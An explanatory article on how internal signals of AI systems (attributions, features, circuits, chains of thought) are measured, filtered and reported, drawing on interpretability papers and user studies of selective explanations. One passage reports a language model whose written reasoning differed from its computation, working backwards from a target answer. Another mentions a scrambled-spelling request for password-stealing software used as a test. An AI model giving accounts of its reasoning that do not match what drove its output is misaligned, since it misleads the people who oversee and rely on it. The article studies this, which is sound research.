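# Choosing which internal facts about an AI system to report to people

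## What can be measured inside an AI system, and why is most of it left out?

Explaining an AI system's output means telling a person how the system arrived at it, such as why a bank's software turned down a loan or why a chatbot gave a particular answer. A customer may want an explanation to contest a refusal, a doctor to judge whether to trust a suggested diagnosis, an engineer to find a fault, and an auditor to check that the system complies with the law. Most methods for producing these explanations come from a research field called explainable AI. A newer field, mechanistic interpretability, studies the internal components of neural networks. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Technocratic XAI* that the two research communities still work mostly separately.

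An explanation includes only some of the facts about a system's internal state, whichever field the method comes from. That state may consist of millions of interdependent values, as Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter pointed out in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2019), and nobody can read that many. An internal signal is anything that one can measure about how a system reached an output. The filter is the rule, program or person that decides which of these signals reach the reader.

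### The kinds of internal signal

The simplest internal signal is an attribution, a number that says how much one input contributed to the output. Take an invented lender that scores loan applications by penalty points and refuses any application with 50 points or more. One applicant has five factors (the usual name for the inputs to a credit model) against her:

| Factor | Penalty points |
|---|---|
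| A: short credit history | 30 |
| B: high card balance | 25 |
| C: a missed payment | 20 |
| D: recent change of address | 10 |
| E: part-time work | 5 |
| Total | 90 |

Her 90 points put her well over the limit, so the lender refuses her. The points are exact attributions because this system only adds them up.

Most AI systems do more than add up separate factors, so a single number per factor is an approximation. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. She would accept that it is a spider only if she learned both that it has eight legs and that it has no wings. Her belief might depend wholly on the legs, wholly on the wings, or weakly on both, but no pair of weights expresses her actual rule, which concerns the combination. The size of the change matters too, since three wings suggest a bee that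 has lost one, while two suggest a fly. Attribution methods for complex models mostly fit a simpler model around the decision and report that model's weights, so the numbers hold for similar cases but may fail for less similar ones.

Much more can be measured in a neural network than its inputs. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes long lists of numbers before it outputs the next token. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines activations as these intermediate numbers. Individual activations are hard to interpret because a single artificial neuron typically responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, patterns in the activations that often correspond to a concept people can name.

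To find features, researchers train a second network. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a "replacement model", which reproduces part of the original model's computation using components called features, only a few of which are active at any one moment. This lets a researcher collect the passages of text that activate a given feature, look for what they have in common and label the feature. Some features respond to a particular word, and others to something more abstract, such as the text being in the middle of an acronym.

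Features that influence one another on the way to an output form a circuit. The companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time. Given an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model completed it with "Austin". The researchers' attribution graph, a diagram of the active features and their estimated effects on each other and on the output, showed Dallas features contributing to Texas features, which together with "capital" features promoted the word "Austin". To test the diagram, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features in their place, and the output changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence for an intermediate "Texas" step, though the graph also contained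 a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that skips it.

The last kind of signal is already in words. Many language models write out a chain of thought, the text that leads up to an answer. The computation underneath can differ from this text, so the text can't be assumed to explain the answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced one case in which the model started from a target answer and computed backwards to an intermediate value that would lead to it, the reverse of the order in its written steps.

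Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active features per token, so a prompt of 50 tokens, about two sentences, has roughly 5,000. Reading their labels at ten seconds each would take almost fourteen hours and would not show which features influenced which. A full attribution graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Each graph covers only one output token, so an answer of 300 tokens would need 300 graphs.

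The figure of a hundred is rough and depends partly on the researchers' settings, since a training penalty controls how sparingly the replacement model uses its features. It also reflects one way of dividing up the computation. The replacement models contained between 300,000 and 30 million features, and the larger ones tended to split a concept into narrower pieces. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the word comes next. So the inventory of internal signals, including how many there are, depends on the method used.

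### Three places where information goes missing

Between the network and the reader, information drops out in the measuring, in the selecting and in the wording.

Measurement comes first because later steps cannot recover what it misses. Language models contain attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and the original circuit-tracing method took the pattern of these movements as given. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the resulting gap with a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, where option B was 1945. The method's graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that responds to text following "(B)". It did not show how the model had picked out 1945 as the right year, because that part of the work ran through attention. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues,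 2025) narrowed this gap by describing a way to explain attention patterns by the features that interact in them and to add this to the graphs.

A graph that shows only active features also leaves out inactive ones, even when their inactivity helps explain the output. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default and suppressed by features for familiar names. When the model invents a fact about a familiar name it has little information on, it does so partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive. Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph by hand, but they must first suspect that it matters, and tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the total computation, even on short, simple prompts.

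Software and researchers also leave out some of what the instruments record. Software prunes each attribution graph, by default to about a tenth of its nodes. Researchers choose which prompts to study and which part of each pruned graph to discuss. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as successes and as a biased sample. A reader who saw only the published graphs would overestimate how often such graphs give insight.

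Someone then has to describe the remaining features in words. In the Dallas example, the label "Texas" covers a group of features, one of which responds specifically to law and government in Texas. The short label is a fair simplification here, because the difference hardly matters to the question being asked. Labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues were able to check their labels for addition features, because they could test a feature on every possible sum of two two-digit numbers and see exactly when it was active. They found many mistakes in the labels they had assigned from examples of text. They had taken one feature to represent sums ending in 5, but it responded to the step before, adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9. Labels for features related to refusal or deception probably have more errors, since they can't be checked this completely.

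These three losses are worth separating because they have different remedies. An auditor can ask for what the filter dropped, because it still exists in a file somewhere. Capturing what the method never recorded requires a better method. An error of wording is in some ways the worst of the three, since the reader has no sign that anything is missing.

### Soundness, completeness and faithfulness

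*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes the soundness of an explanation from its completeness, using terms borrowed from formal logic. Soundness is the extent to which each part of an explanation is true of the underlying system ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness is the extent to which the explanation describes all of that system ("the whole truth").

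The researchers built a music recommender in which they could vary soundness and completeness independently. The program found the 15 listeners whose taste was closest to a participant's, took artists from their collections, and then chose songs by the combined vote of 100 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on properties such as tempo and energy. To lower soundness, the researchers gave a false explanation, describing the choice of song as if it had come from a much simpler model with a single test. To lower completeness, they showed participants only five of the 15 similar listeners, which left out information but said nothing false.

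Soundness depends only on the statements an explanation contains, so deleting statements from an accurate explanation never makes it less sound. Each deletion does make it less complete. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a model with 10,000 inputs and an explanation that mentions the ten most informative for each prediction. All ten statements may be correct while 9,990 inputs go unmentioned. Whether that is a bad omission depends on how much the ten contributed, which the explanation doesn't include. The multiple-choice graph is a plainer case of a sound but badly incomplete explanation. A feature for text following "(B)" did promote the answer "B", but a reader learns almost nothing from this about why the model answered correctly.

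Most people don't need an explanation that is complete in the 2013 definition's sense of covering the whole system. Philosophers distinguish full scientific explanations, which trace an entire causal chain, from the partial explanations of ordinary life, which explain why a particular event occurred. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that calls for explainable AI are in effect calls for the ordinary kind. The useful measure of completeness for a single decision is therefore how much of what drove that output the explanation covers. For example, the applicant with 90 penalty points doesn't need to know the rules for business loans.

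An explanation is faithful when it agrees with what actually drove the output, so it has to be both sound and complete. On a strict reading, almost every explanation of a large network fails this test, because some part of the computation is always missing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) called this all-or-nothing standard potentially unrealistic and proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. That seems right. A short explanation has to omit things, so it should be judged by how much of the output the omitted signals account for and whether the reader can find that out.

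Selecting which statements to report lowers completeness but not soundness, as long as those statements keep their meaning on their own. A wrong label lowers soundness. Measurement can lower both, because a replacement model may reach the right output by a different route from the original. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests on a small 18-layer language model, the largest replacement model, running on its own, produced the same next token as the original about half the time. For the graph of a particular prompt, they add a correction that makes the outputs match exactly, but they acknowledge that matching outputs do not guarantee matching mechanisms, so they suppress features in the original model to check.

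### Reasons for leaving a signal out

Filters drop signals for a handful of recurring reasons, and some are better than others.

The most common reason for leaving a measurement out is that the effect is tiny. When the 18-layer model, a smaller relative of Claude 3.5 Haiku, completed the acronym for a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", the prompt had already supplied the N, and the word "National" had minimal measured influence on the remaining letters. However, Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word had most of its influence by steering attention, which their graphs did not explain. A filter based on size can't distinguish a small effect from one that the method measures poorly.

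Duplication is a better reason to leave detail out. On the same prompt, three separate features responded to the word "Digital", each to a different combination of capitals and context. The acronym depended only on the word starting with D, and all three promoted the same later features, so the researchers could merge them into one box in the diagram without losing anything relevant to the question. The same merger would hide the answer on a prompt where capitalization mattered.

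Some signals go unreported because nobody can interpret them. The replacement model never reproduces the original exactly, and the difference appears in the graphs as "error nodes", which influence other nodes but can't be interpreted or traced to a source. The named features usually explain enough of the model's behavior without them. But in one test, the researchers entered a request for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not use the graph to trace the refusal to its source, and a report based only on named features would have omitted most of what happened on those words.

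A signal can also be large, distinct and easy to name but irrelevant to the question. Lindsey and colleagues call such parts of a graph "boring" circuits. In an addition problem, many active features only indicate that the text is about numbers, and many others make the output more likely to be a number. The model could not do the sum without them, but they don't explain why it answered 95 in particular, because they would have been just as active for 94.

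A fact may also be left out because the reader already knows it or can't use it. A loan officer, for example, does not need to be told that a missed payment counts against an applicant. Dhar and colleagues divide the audience into developers, operators such as doctors and bankers, validators such as auditors, and subjects, who are the patients or customers affected by the output. They match circuit tracing only to developers. For the other three groups they recommend counterfactuals, which state what the output would have been if something had been different. A patient can do less with a diagram of several hundred features than with one good counterfactual, even though the diagram contains more information.

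Finally, the owner of the system may withhold a signal that the reader would find interesting and could use. A lender may treat its table of points as a trade secret because a competitor could copy it. Developers of language models may show users a reasoning summary, which is a shortened version of the chain of thought, and withhold the original. Owners also worry that people will game the system. If applicants learn that a recent change of address loses them ten points, some will put their old address on the form.

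Omitting signals that are negligible, repetitive, irrelevant, familiar or unusable helps readers, whose attention is limited, while trade secrecy helps the owner. Nobody benefits when a signal is left out because it cannot be named, so the honest course is to mark the gap. Anthropic's researchers do this by including error nodes in their graphs. Readers cannot interpret these nodes, but they can see how much of the explanation is missing.

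The distinction is hard to apply because an owner can claim that an omission helps the reader when it actually serves the owner. A lender that prefers not to publish its points may say that they would confuse customers, and this will be true of some customers. It helps to start from what the person is trying to achieve, as Dhar and colleagues do. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal can use the line about a missed payment, especially if that line is wrong.

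Fear of gaming gives a lender some reason to withhold certain factors, but not all five. Honest applicants also lose when others falsify their forms, because a lender that trusts its score less may lower the limit for everybody. However, the argument covers only facts that an applicant can misreport or alter for show. It has some force for the change of address, but very little for the length of a credit history, which the lender can look up for itself.

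## Which facts are relevant to the person asking?

A lender willing to disclose all five of the applicant's factors would still have to decide which to mention. When people explain things to each other, they rarely start with the largest factor, though that is the obvious rule. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research from philosophy and psychology and concluded that people almost never expect a complete list of causes. They pick one or two, and their choices follow regular patterns.

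One of his examples is a short story that psychologists have used in experiments, about a Mr. Jones who dies in a car crash. The story is a few paragraphs long, but a full diagram of what led to the crash has over 20 events and 30 causes. People who explain the crash mention only a few of them.

### The contrast in the question

Someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else. Philosophers call the event the fact and the alternative the foil. Miller gives the example of asking why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action.

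Suppose the applicant with 90 points has a friend with a short credit history and part-time work (A and E, 35 points), and the same lender approved him. She asks, "Why me and not my friend?" A and E can't explain the difference, because both applicants have them. B, C and D explain it, because they account for the 55-point difference between the two scores. This explanation leaves out A, the largest factor, even though A makes up a third of her total.

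The psychologist Denis Hilton calls this backgrounding. A cause that the fact and the foil share is still a cause but is no longer worth mentioning. He distinguishes this from discounting, where people stop believing that something was a cause. A lender that leaves out credit history should therefore avoid implying that it didn't count.

Miller credits Germund Hesslow with the first clear definition of a contrastive explanation. It relates an object, a set of comparison objects, and a property that the object has and the others lack. For Hesslow, the best explanation highlights the most differences, so naming B, C and D is better than naming B alone. This seems to give D too much weight. If the friend had also changed his address recently, he would have had 45 points and the lender would still have approved him. A high card balance would have taken him to 60 and a missed payment to 55, and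 the lender would have rejected him in either case. The contrast is a good way to narrow down the factors at first, but the size of each remaining factor's effect still matters.

Different foils lead to different answers about the same decision. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber distinguish contrasts between two objects, between two properties of one object, and between one object at two times. The applicant could ask why the lender approved her friend and not her, why it refused her outright instead of offering a smaller loan, or why it refused her this year after approving her last year. The answer to the last question is whatever has changed since then. Van Bouwel and Weber also think some questions have no foil. These tend to come from curiosity, and a full answer to them gives the whole causal story.

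People often don't say which alternative, or foil, they have in mind. Assuming that "why did you refuse me?" means "why did you refuse me instead of approving me?" doesn't narrow down which causes to report. The philosopher Peter Lipton showed that answering the second question amounts to giving all of them. Miller suggests asking the person for the foil where possible and inferring it otherwise. Asking is surely safer for a lender, because a wrong guess leads it to answer a question the applicant didn't ask, however accurately.

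Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people select facts by contrast when they explain something. Chin-Parker and Cantelon had one group describe a set of robots and another explain why each robot belonged to its category. The first group mentioned more attributes overall, while the second concentrated on those that distinguished the categories. This shows how people build explanations, but not whether contrastive explanations help people make better decisions.

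### Unusual, controllable and unfamiliar causes

People also prefer unusual causes. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky gave participants one of two versions of the Jones story, in which he either took an unusual route home or took his normal route but left early. They asked participants to complete a sentence beginning "if only", as a member of his family might. Participants tended to change whichever detail was unusual, though they did not simply pick the least probable event. When other participants took the side of the teenager whose truck hit Jones, they more often changed something the teenager had done. The cause people single out therefore depends partly on whose position they take.

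People are also more inclined to imagine undoing events that someone controlled. Girotto and colleagues told participants about a Mr. Bianchi, whose wife died after he came home late and found her unconscious. Four things had delayed him, including a decision to stop at a bar. When asked which event they would undo, participants overwhelmingly chose the bar, wherever it came in the sequence and whether or not it was unusual for him. They were less likely to undo a stop he was forced to make, such as one for an asthma attack. A further experiment, by McCloy and Byrne, found that people also prefer to undo inappropriate actions, such as stopping for a burger on the way home.

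All of these experiments used stories about human misfortune, and participants mostly had to say what they would undo. The results don't establish that people want the same things from an explanation of a credit score, although Miller finds that people seem to select explanations by similar criteria. He also describes the selection as biased. Participants blamed the bar without being told that it had caused the longest delay. A preference for controllable causes helps someone who wants a different result next time, but it can mislead someone who wants to know what mattered most.

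Another criterion is what the listener already knows. The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity with four maxims: be truthful, give enough information but not too much, be relevant, and be clear. Hilton applied these maxims to explanation. A good explainer works out which gap in the listener's knowledge prompted the question and fills it, leaving out causes they both take for granted.

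In the loan example, these criteria produce different lists, and none matches a ranking by size. Suppose the applicant missed her payment because the bill went to her old address, so she doesn't know she missed it.

| Factor | Points | Absent from her friend's file | Probably news to her | She can change it this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short credit history | 30 | No | No | No |
| B: high card balance | 25 | Yes | No | Yes |
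| C: a missed payment | 20 | Yes | Yes | No |
| D: recent change of address | 10 | Yes | No | No |
| E: part-time work | 5 | No | No | Yes |

A ranks first by size but has a "no" in every other column. If the lender can mention only one factor, C is the best choice for someone who suspects a mistake, and B for someone who plans to apply again. Even the third column is not clear-cut, because the applicant may know that she moved but not that the lender counts it against her.

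The last column could mislead her. If the lender mentions only B and E, she might pay off her card and find full-time work. That would bring her down to 60 points, and the lender would refuse her again. A list of things she can change is useful only if the lender also tells her whether changing them would be enough.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl turned some of these ideas into mathematics. In their model, each variable either has a value fixed from outside or depends on other variables. In Miller's informal summary, a set of facts is an actual cause of an event if the facts are true and the event happened, the event would not have happened if the facts had been different in some way, and the set includes nothing irrelevant.

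This definition of a cause does not mention a listener. Halpern and Pearl added one in the second part of *Causes and Explanations* (2005), where they represent what a person knows by the set of situations she considers possible. Some facts explain an event to her if they meet four conditions:

1. The event happens in every situation she considers possible. In other words, she already accepts that it happened.
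2. In every one of those situations where the stated facts are true, they help to cause the event.
3. No smaller selection of the stated facts meets the second condition.
4. She considers it possible that the stated facts are true, and also possible that they are false. If she already knew them, they would explain nothing to her.

Suppose the applicant has seen the table of points and knows that the lender counted A, D and E against her, which makes 45. She doesn't know whether it also counted B, C or both. She would be refused in all three cases, with totals of 70, 65 and 90, so the first condition holds. "You have a high card balance" meets the other three conditions. It meets the second even if the lender counted both B and C. Removing B alone would then leave her with 65 points, still enough for a refusal, but Halpern and Pearl's test for a cause lets us set other factors aside, and without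 C, the card balance raises her total from 45 to 70.

"You missed a payment" also satisfies the definition. "You have a high card balance and you missed a payment" fails the third condition because either fact alone would be enough. "You have a short credit history" fails the fourth because she already knows it. The definition therefore excludes the largest factor and allows two answers without giving a way to choose between them.

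Halpern and Pearl call a fact a partial explanation if it explains an event in most, but not all, of the situations a person considers possible. For example, a woman's trip to the Canary Islands explains her tan unless the weather there was bad and she got the tan at a salon. A partial explanation is better when the exception is less likely. They also measure its explanatory power, which is the probability that the stated fact, if true, would cause the event, given what the listener believed before learning that the event had happened. "She went to the Canary Islands" has high explanatory power if people would have expected the trip to give her a tan. "She has a short credit history" has less for someone unfamiliar with the case, since 30 points are not enough for a refusal.

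Under this definition, how good an explanation is depends on what the person receiving it already knows. This makes the definition hard to apply in practice. A lender would have to know which situations each applicant considers possible, and it usually has little basis even for a guess.

### Asking users what they consider relevant

In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to get this kind of information directly from people. Participants judged whether movie reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI system. The researchers trained the system on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it classified 85.2% of the test reviews correctly. For each review, participants saw the system's prediction and the ten words that had contributed most to it, colored blue for positive and red for negative. The words came from LIME, an attribution method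 that fits a simpler model around a single decision. They often included "this", "is" and "movie", which few people would use to judge a review.

To build the filter, the researchers asked people which words mattered in ten sample reviews. They used the answers to train a small statistical model to predict whether people would consider each word in a new review relevant. If the model predicted that people would consider a highlighted word irrelevant, the word turned gray but stayed visible, so participants could still see that it had influenced the system.

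The first experiment had 118 participants in three groups. A control group gave no input and saw all ten words in color. The second group wrote down the words they would rely on themselves, and the third said whether they agreed with each word the system had highlighted. Each person in these two groups then had a personal filter. Everyone judged the same 20 reviews, and the system was wrong about half of them.

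The filters had no statistically significant effect on accuracy or on over-reliance (following the system's advice when it is wrong). If anything, people who had written down their own words did slightly worse than the control group. Both groups with filters rated the system as more useful than the control group did and reported understanding it better, although the difference in understanding was borderline significant for the second group. Both also found the work more mentally demanding.

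Lai and colleagues offer two reasons for the lack of improvement. Participants made many of their mistakes on just two of the 20 reviews, so the result depended heavily on which reviews the researchers happened to choose. The second group's words also made poor filters. Its members each wrote down about 11 different words, mostly words of praise, while people in the third group approved about 52. The filters built from the shorter lists often grayed out "best" and "like".

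In the second experiment, none of the 161 participants gave any input. The researchers built a single filter from the majority opinion of the third group in the first experiment. They compared filtered and unfiltered explanations twice, once on the same 20 reviews and once on reviews drawn at random for each participant. The random reviews gave these results:

| | All ten words in color | Irrelevant words in gray |
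|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Followed the system overall | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| Followed the system when it was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |

The first three differences between the columns are statistically significant. Since the system was wrong half of the time, we can also infer from the figures that participants followed its correct advice roughly 94% of the time without the filter and 95% with it, so almost all of the benefit came from rejecting bad advice.

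On the original 20 reviews, the filter again made no significant difference to decisions, and the trend was slightly negative. Lai and colleagues blame the unusual sample. This is plausible, but each group had only about 40 people, and one positive result out of two comparisons needs to be replicated. The benefit would also be smaller in ordinary use, where the system would be wrong much less than half the time. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 85.2% of the time, the filter would raise their accuracy from about 88% to 91%.

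Perceived understanding improved on both sets of reviews in the second experiment. Participants reported it by rating how far they agreed with a single statement, that they had a good understanding of how the AI makes predictions. The experiment did not test whether they could predict what the system would do. A filter that makes a system's reasoning look more sensible than it is could raise this rating while worsening people's actual understanding.

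In the second experiment, participants no longer rated the system as more useful or reported extra mental effort. Lai and colleagues conclude that participants in the first experiment had valued giving their own input and having some control over the system. A panel saves users the work but also takes away that control. It suits judgments on which most people agree, such as whether "annoying" is a negative word, but would work much less well for deciding what a loan applicant can change, because the answer varies from person to person.

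### Turning theories of selection into prompts

A language model can apply the criteria without collecting input from users. *iLLuMinaTE* (Swamy, Romano and colleagues, 2024) used prompts based on theories from Miller's review to produce feedback for students on online courses. A neural network first predicted whether a student would pass, using 45 measures of behavior over the first five weeks, such as the number of study sessions. One of three explanation methods then picked out the measures that mattered most to the prediction. A language model received these, along with the student's values for the measures and a description of the course, and wrote a report following one theory of selection. A second prompt turned the report into a message of at most 200 words.

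The prompt for unusual causes told the model to prefer abnormal, recent and controllable ones. Another asked for relevant causes that the student did not already know. One of two contrastive prompts told the model to choose a foil, then find the causes that distinguished it from the fact. The prompt named after Pearl asked for a minimal set of factors that would reverse the prediction if they changed. It omitted Halpern and Pearl's condition about the listener's knowledge. Other prompts used statistical relevance and how necessary and robust a cause was. A baseline prompt only told the model to think step by step.

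Some of these instructions require information that the model doesn't have. In the published example, the prompt didn't include what the student already knew or the figures for other students, which the model needs to tell what is unusual. Each value was scaled from 0 for the lowest in the course to 1 for the highest, so a student with 0.09 for study sessions may be typical if a few classmates study far more than everyone else. One language model nevertheless reported that this value was well below average.

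The explanation method also limits which facts the language model can be prompted to select, because the model receives only the measures that the method lists. Swamy's doctoral thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), reports that five explanation methods disagreed systematically about the same students and prediction models. A different method could therefore give the language model different facts to choose from.

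Swamy and colleagues produced 21,915 explanations with three language models from 2024 and checked whether these followed the instructions. GPT-4o, one of the three, did most of the marking, after agreeing with human experts on about 95% of answers in a trial. Average scores were above 0.8 out of 1 for every prompt. On one question, whether the report was based on the results of the explanation method, the simpler contrastive prompt scored between 0.45 and 0.65, while the fuller version scored at least 0.98. Part of this gap may come from the marking, because reports from the simpler prompt had to be based "only" on those results, and reports from the fuller one "largely".

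The researchers then asked 114 university students to imagine that they were taking the courses and to compare explanations. The students preferred one of the new explanations to the output of a standard method 89.52% of the time, but each choice included three new explanations and one standard one, so picking at random would have given 75%. Ratings did not differ significantly between the theories. The students may have liked the clear, friendly prose and the advice, which all the new explanations had, more than any particular way of selecting facts.

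Each participant also chose an action to take in the following week. To estimate the benefit, the researchers raised the matching measures for simulated students and reran a prediction model. Predicted performance improved by 13.5% to 20.7% on average, depending on the explanation method. This shows that the participants chose actions that raise predicted performance, but it is not evidence that real students would learn more.

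### The odd fact that shows the system is wrong

A filter that keeps only the facts people expect to matter will remove unexpected ones, and an unexpected fact may be the only sign that the system has gone wrong. Suppose that 20 of the applicant's 90 points came from filling in the form in capital letters instead of from a missed payment. If the lender asked a panel of loan officers which factors were relevant to risk, none of them would name capital letters, and a filter trained on their answers would hide the factor she most needed to see.

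Lai and colleagues describe "a fundamental tension between selectivity and faithfulness of explanations". They also observe that people rarely explain things to help the listener find flaws in their reasoning. An AI system that imitates human explanations may therefore copy this habit, which suits the explainer. Miller suggests that persuading someone that a decision is right could sometimes matter more than giving its true cause, for example when the goal is to get the person to do something beneficial. This principle is risky for a system whose decision may be wrong.

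Their data suggest the opposite, at least for movie reviews. With the filter, people caught more of the system's mistakes. When the system was wrong, the share of colored words that supported the correct answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5%, because many of the words that turned gray had been pushing the system towards its mistake. This made the evidence for the right answer easier for participants to see.

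This result doesn't settle the objection, because the filter left the irrelevant words visible in gray. Lai and colleagues suggest that these words may have shown participants how the system's reasoning differed from a person's. If so, a gray word such as "this" was a warning sign, and deleting it would have removed the warning. No group in either experiment saw explanations with the irrelevant words deleted, so we can't tell from the data which account is right. Participants could also read each review and judge it for themselves, whereas an applicant who sees only a list of reasons has no comparable way to check the lender's decision.

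The published example from Swamy and colleagues shows how an odd fact can go unnoticed. The network predicted with 99.74% confidence that a student would pass a course that only 23.1% of students passed, even though the student's values for study sessions and video clicks in week 5 were near the bottom of the scale. A teacher would want to find out whether there was a good reason for the prediction or an error in the network or its data.

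When prompted for unusual causes, two of the language models picked out the low activity in week 5. They treated it as a study problem and advised the student on what to work on next, without questioning the prediction. The third model described the same values as "high engagement" and praised the student for it. The second prompt also told the models not to mention the prediction, so a student reading the output could not have compared the low activity with it.

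In this example, the filter found the odd fact, but it became study advice because of the message's purpose. Lai and colleagues therefore recommend different filters for different purposes. Someone deciding whether a review is positive needs the relevant words. An engineer looking for faults needs the abnormal ones, and Lai and colleagues suggest asking engineers which inputs the system should not use. An auditor looking for discrimination needs to see race, gender and inputs that may stand in for them, such as zip codes. When faithfulness is critical, they recommend keeping the whole original explanation and highlighting parts of it.

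The applicant may belong to more than one of these groups, because she wants to know what to change but may also need to find out whether the lender has made a mistake. A filter could serve both purposes by treating a large, unexpected effect as a reason to report a factor. Under this rule, a panel's low rating would be enough to drop a factor worth 5 points, but a factor worth 20 points would stay on the list with a note that it is unusual. The applicant would then learn that the capital letters counted and could ask the lender why.

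## How many reasons should a person be given?

The applicant's list should now contain the factors that suit her purpose, plus any large one that looks out of place. If the list gets too long, she will stop using it. No experiment has found the best number of reasons, and most laws don't set one either. Extra detail has helped people understand a system, left their decisions unchanged or made them worse at noticing mistakes, depending on the task and what researchers measured. The closest thing to an official figure is in the comments on an American credit rule, which describe more than four reasons as unlikely to help.

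### Understanding a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues gave 17 people longer or shorter explanations of the music recommender described earlier. The participants, none of whom had a background in computer science, listened to up to eight recommended songs with a set of paper sheets to consult. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the system had chosen it. Each person received one of four versions of the sheets:

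| Version | Account of why the system chose the song | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | A sample of the 100 decision trees it used | 15 | Yes |
| Medium | One simplified tree | 10 | No |
| Sound but incomplete | A sample of the 100 decision trees it used | 5 | No |
| Complete but unsound | A single test | 15 | Yes |

The researchers scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10, based on the number of correct statements minus incorrect ones. People with the fullest sheets got three of the four highest scores, while most of those with the medium version were near the bottom. People with the sound but incomplete version also scored badly. The researchers had expected the fullest sheets to overwhelm people and the medium version to be the best compromise.

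The accurate account of the song choice was dense and hard to read. People who received it expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail an average of 7.0 times each, against 3.3 for the others. Kulesza and colleagues suspect that it drew attention away from the rest of the material, and they report that people who had it looked at the overview only about half as often as people with the simplest account. That comparison looks unreliable, because one of the two groups with the accurate account had no overview to look at.

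Participants thought the complete but unsound sheets were most worth the effort, yet the three lowest trust ratings also came from people who received them. One person could not understand why the sheet kept listing loudness as the reason and never energy. If users won't read the full explanation, Kulesza and colleagues advise designers to simplify it before leaving parts out. This is reasonable for a playlist but poor advice for a lender, because applicants can't correct or contest a decision if the reason they were given wasn't the real one.

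Four or five people per version is too few to support firm conclusions. A researcher also questioned the participants throughout sessions of up to two hours, so they probably studied the sheets far more closely than most people study a letter from a bank.

### Noticing a model's mistakes

A much larger set of experiments gives less support for adding detail. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with help from a simple model. The model added up amounts for an apartment's properties, such as $350,000 for each bathroom. One version used two factors (bathrooms and floor area) and the other used eight. Some participants saw the amounts and others saw only the resulting price. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions gave the same rounded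 price for almost all of them, so any difference in behavior came from the presentation.

In the first of four experiments, 1,250 people judged ten ordinary New York apartments and then two odd ones. Those who saw two factors with their amounts were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on the ordinary apartments, they were no more likely to follow its predictions than people who saw eight factors and no amounts. Participants would have done better to follow the model more closely on those apartments, because its estimates were better than their own.

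The oddest apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high, since the bathrooms alone added $1,050,000. People who could see the amounts corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though the amounts showed its cause. The researchers saw no strong effect of the number of factors on whether people corrected mistakes. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results.

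Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the strange layout of the apartment. In the fourth experiment, they gave 800 people the two-factor model and showed half of them a message in red about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Again, people who saw the amounts corrected the model less when there was no message, but the difference was not statistically significant when there was one.

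Two amounts are not much of an overload, though. People who learned the price of a bathroom may instead have simply accepted the model's arithmetic. In a pilot study, participants who saw the two amounts made estimates closer to the model's even before they saw its prediction for that apartment. The message would help in either case, because it told people to think about the feature that the model handled badly.

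The problem did not appear in the third experiment, which had 1,000 participants. They estimated every price before learning that a model existed, and those who later saw the amounts corrected its mistakes about as well as the rest. Making their own estimates first may have led them to notice the odd apartments, but the researchers changed several things at once, so this explanation is a guess.

The number of factors did seem to matter when people also saw the amounts. In the first two experiments, people shown eight factors and eight amounts did worst at guessing the model's predictions, following them and estimating prices. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the rest.

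### Reading a language model's reasoning

With a language model, the choice is usually whether to show the whole chain of thought, a summary of it, or only the answer. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested these options on 559 people. Each worked through ten logic problems like those in the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and had to consult an AI model on every one.

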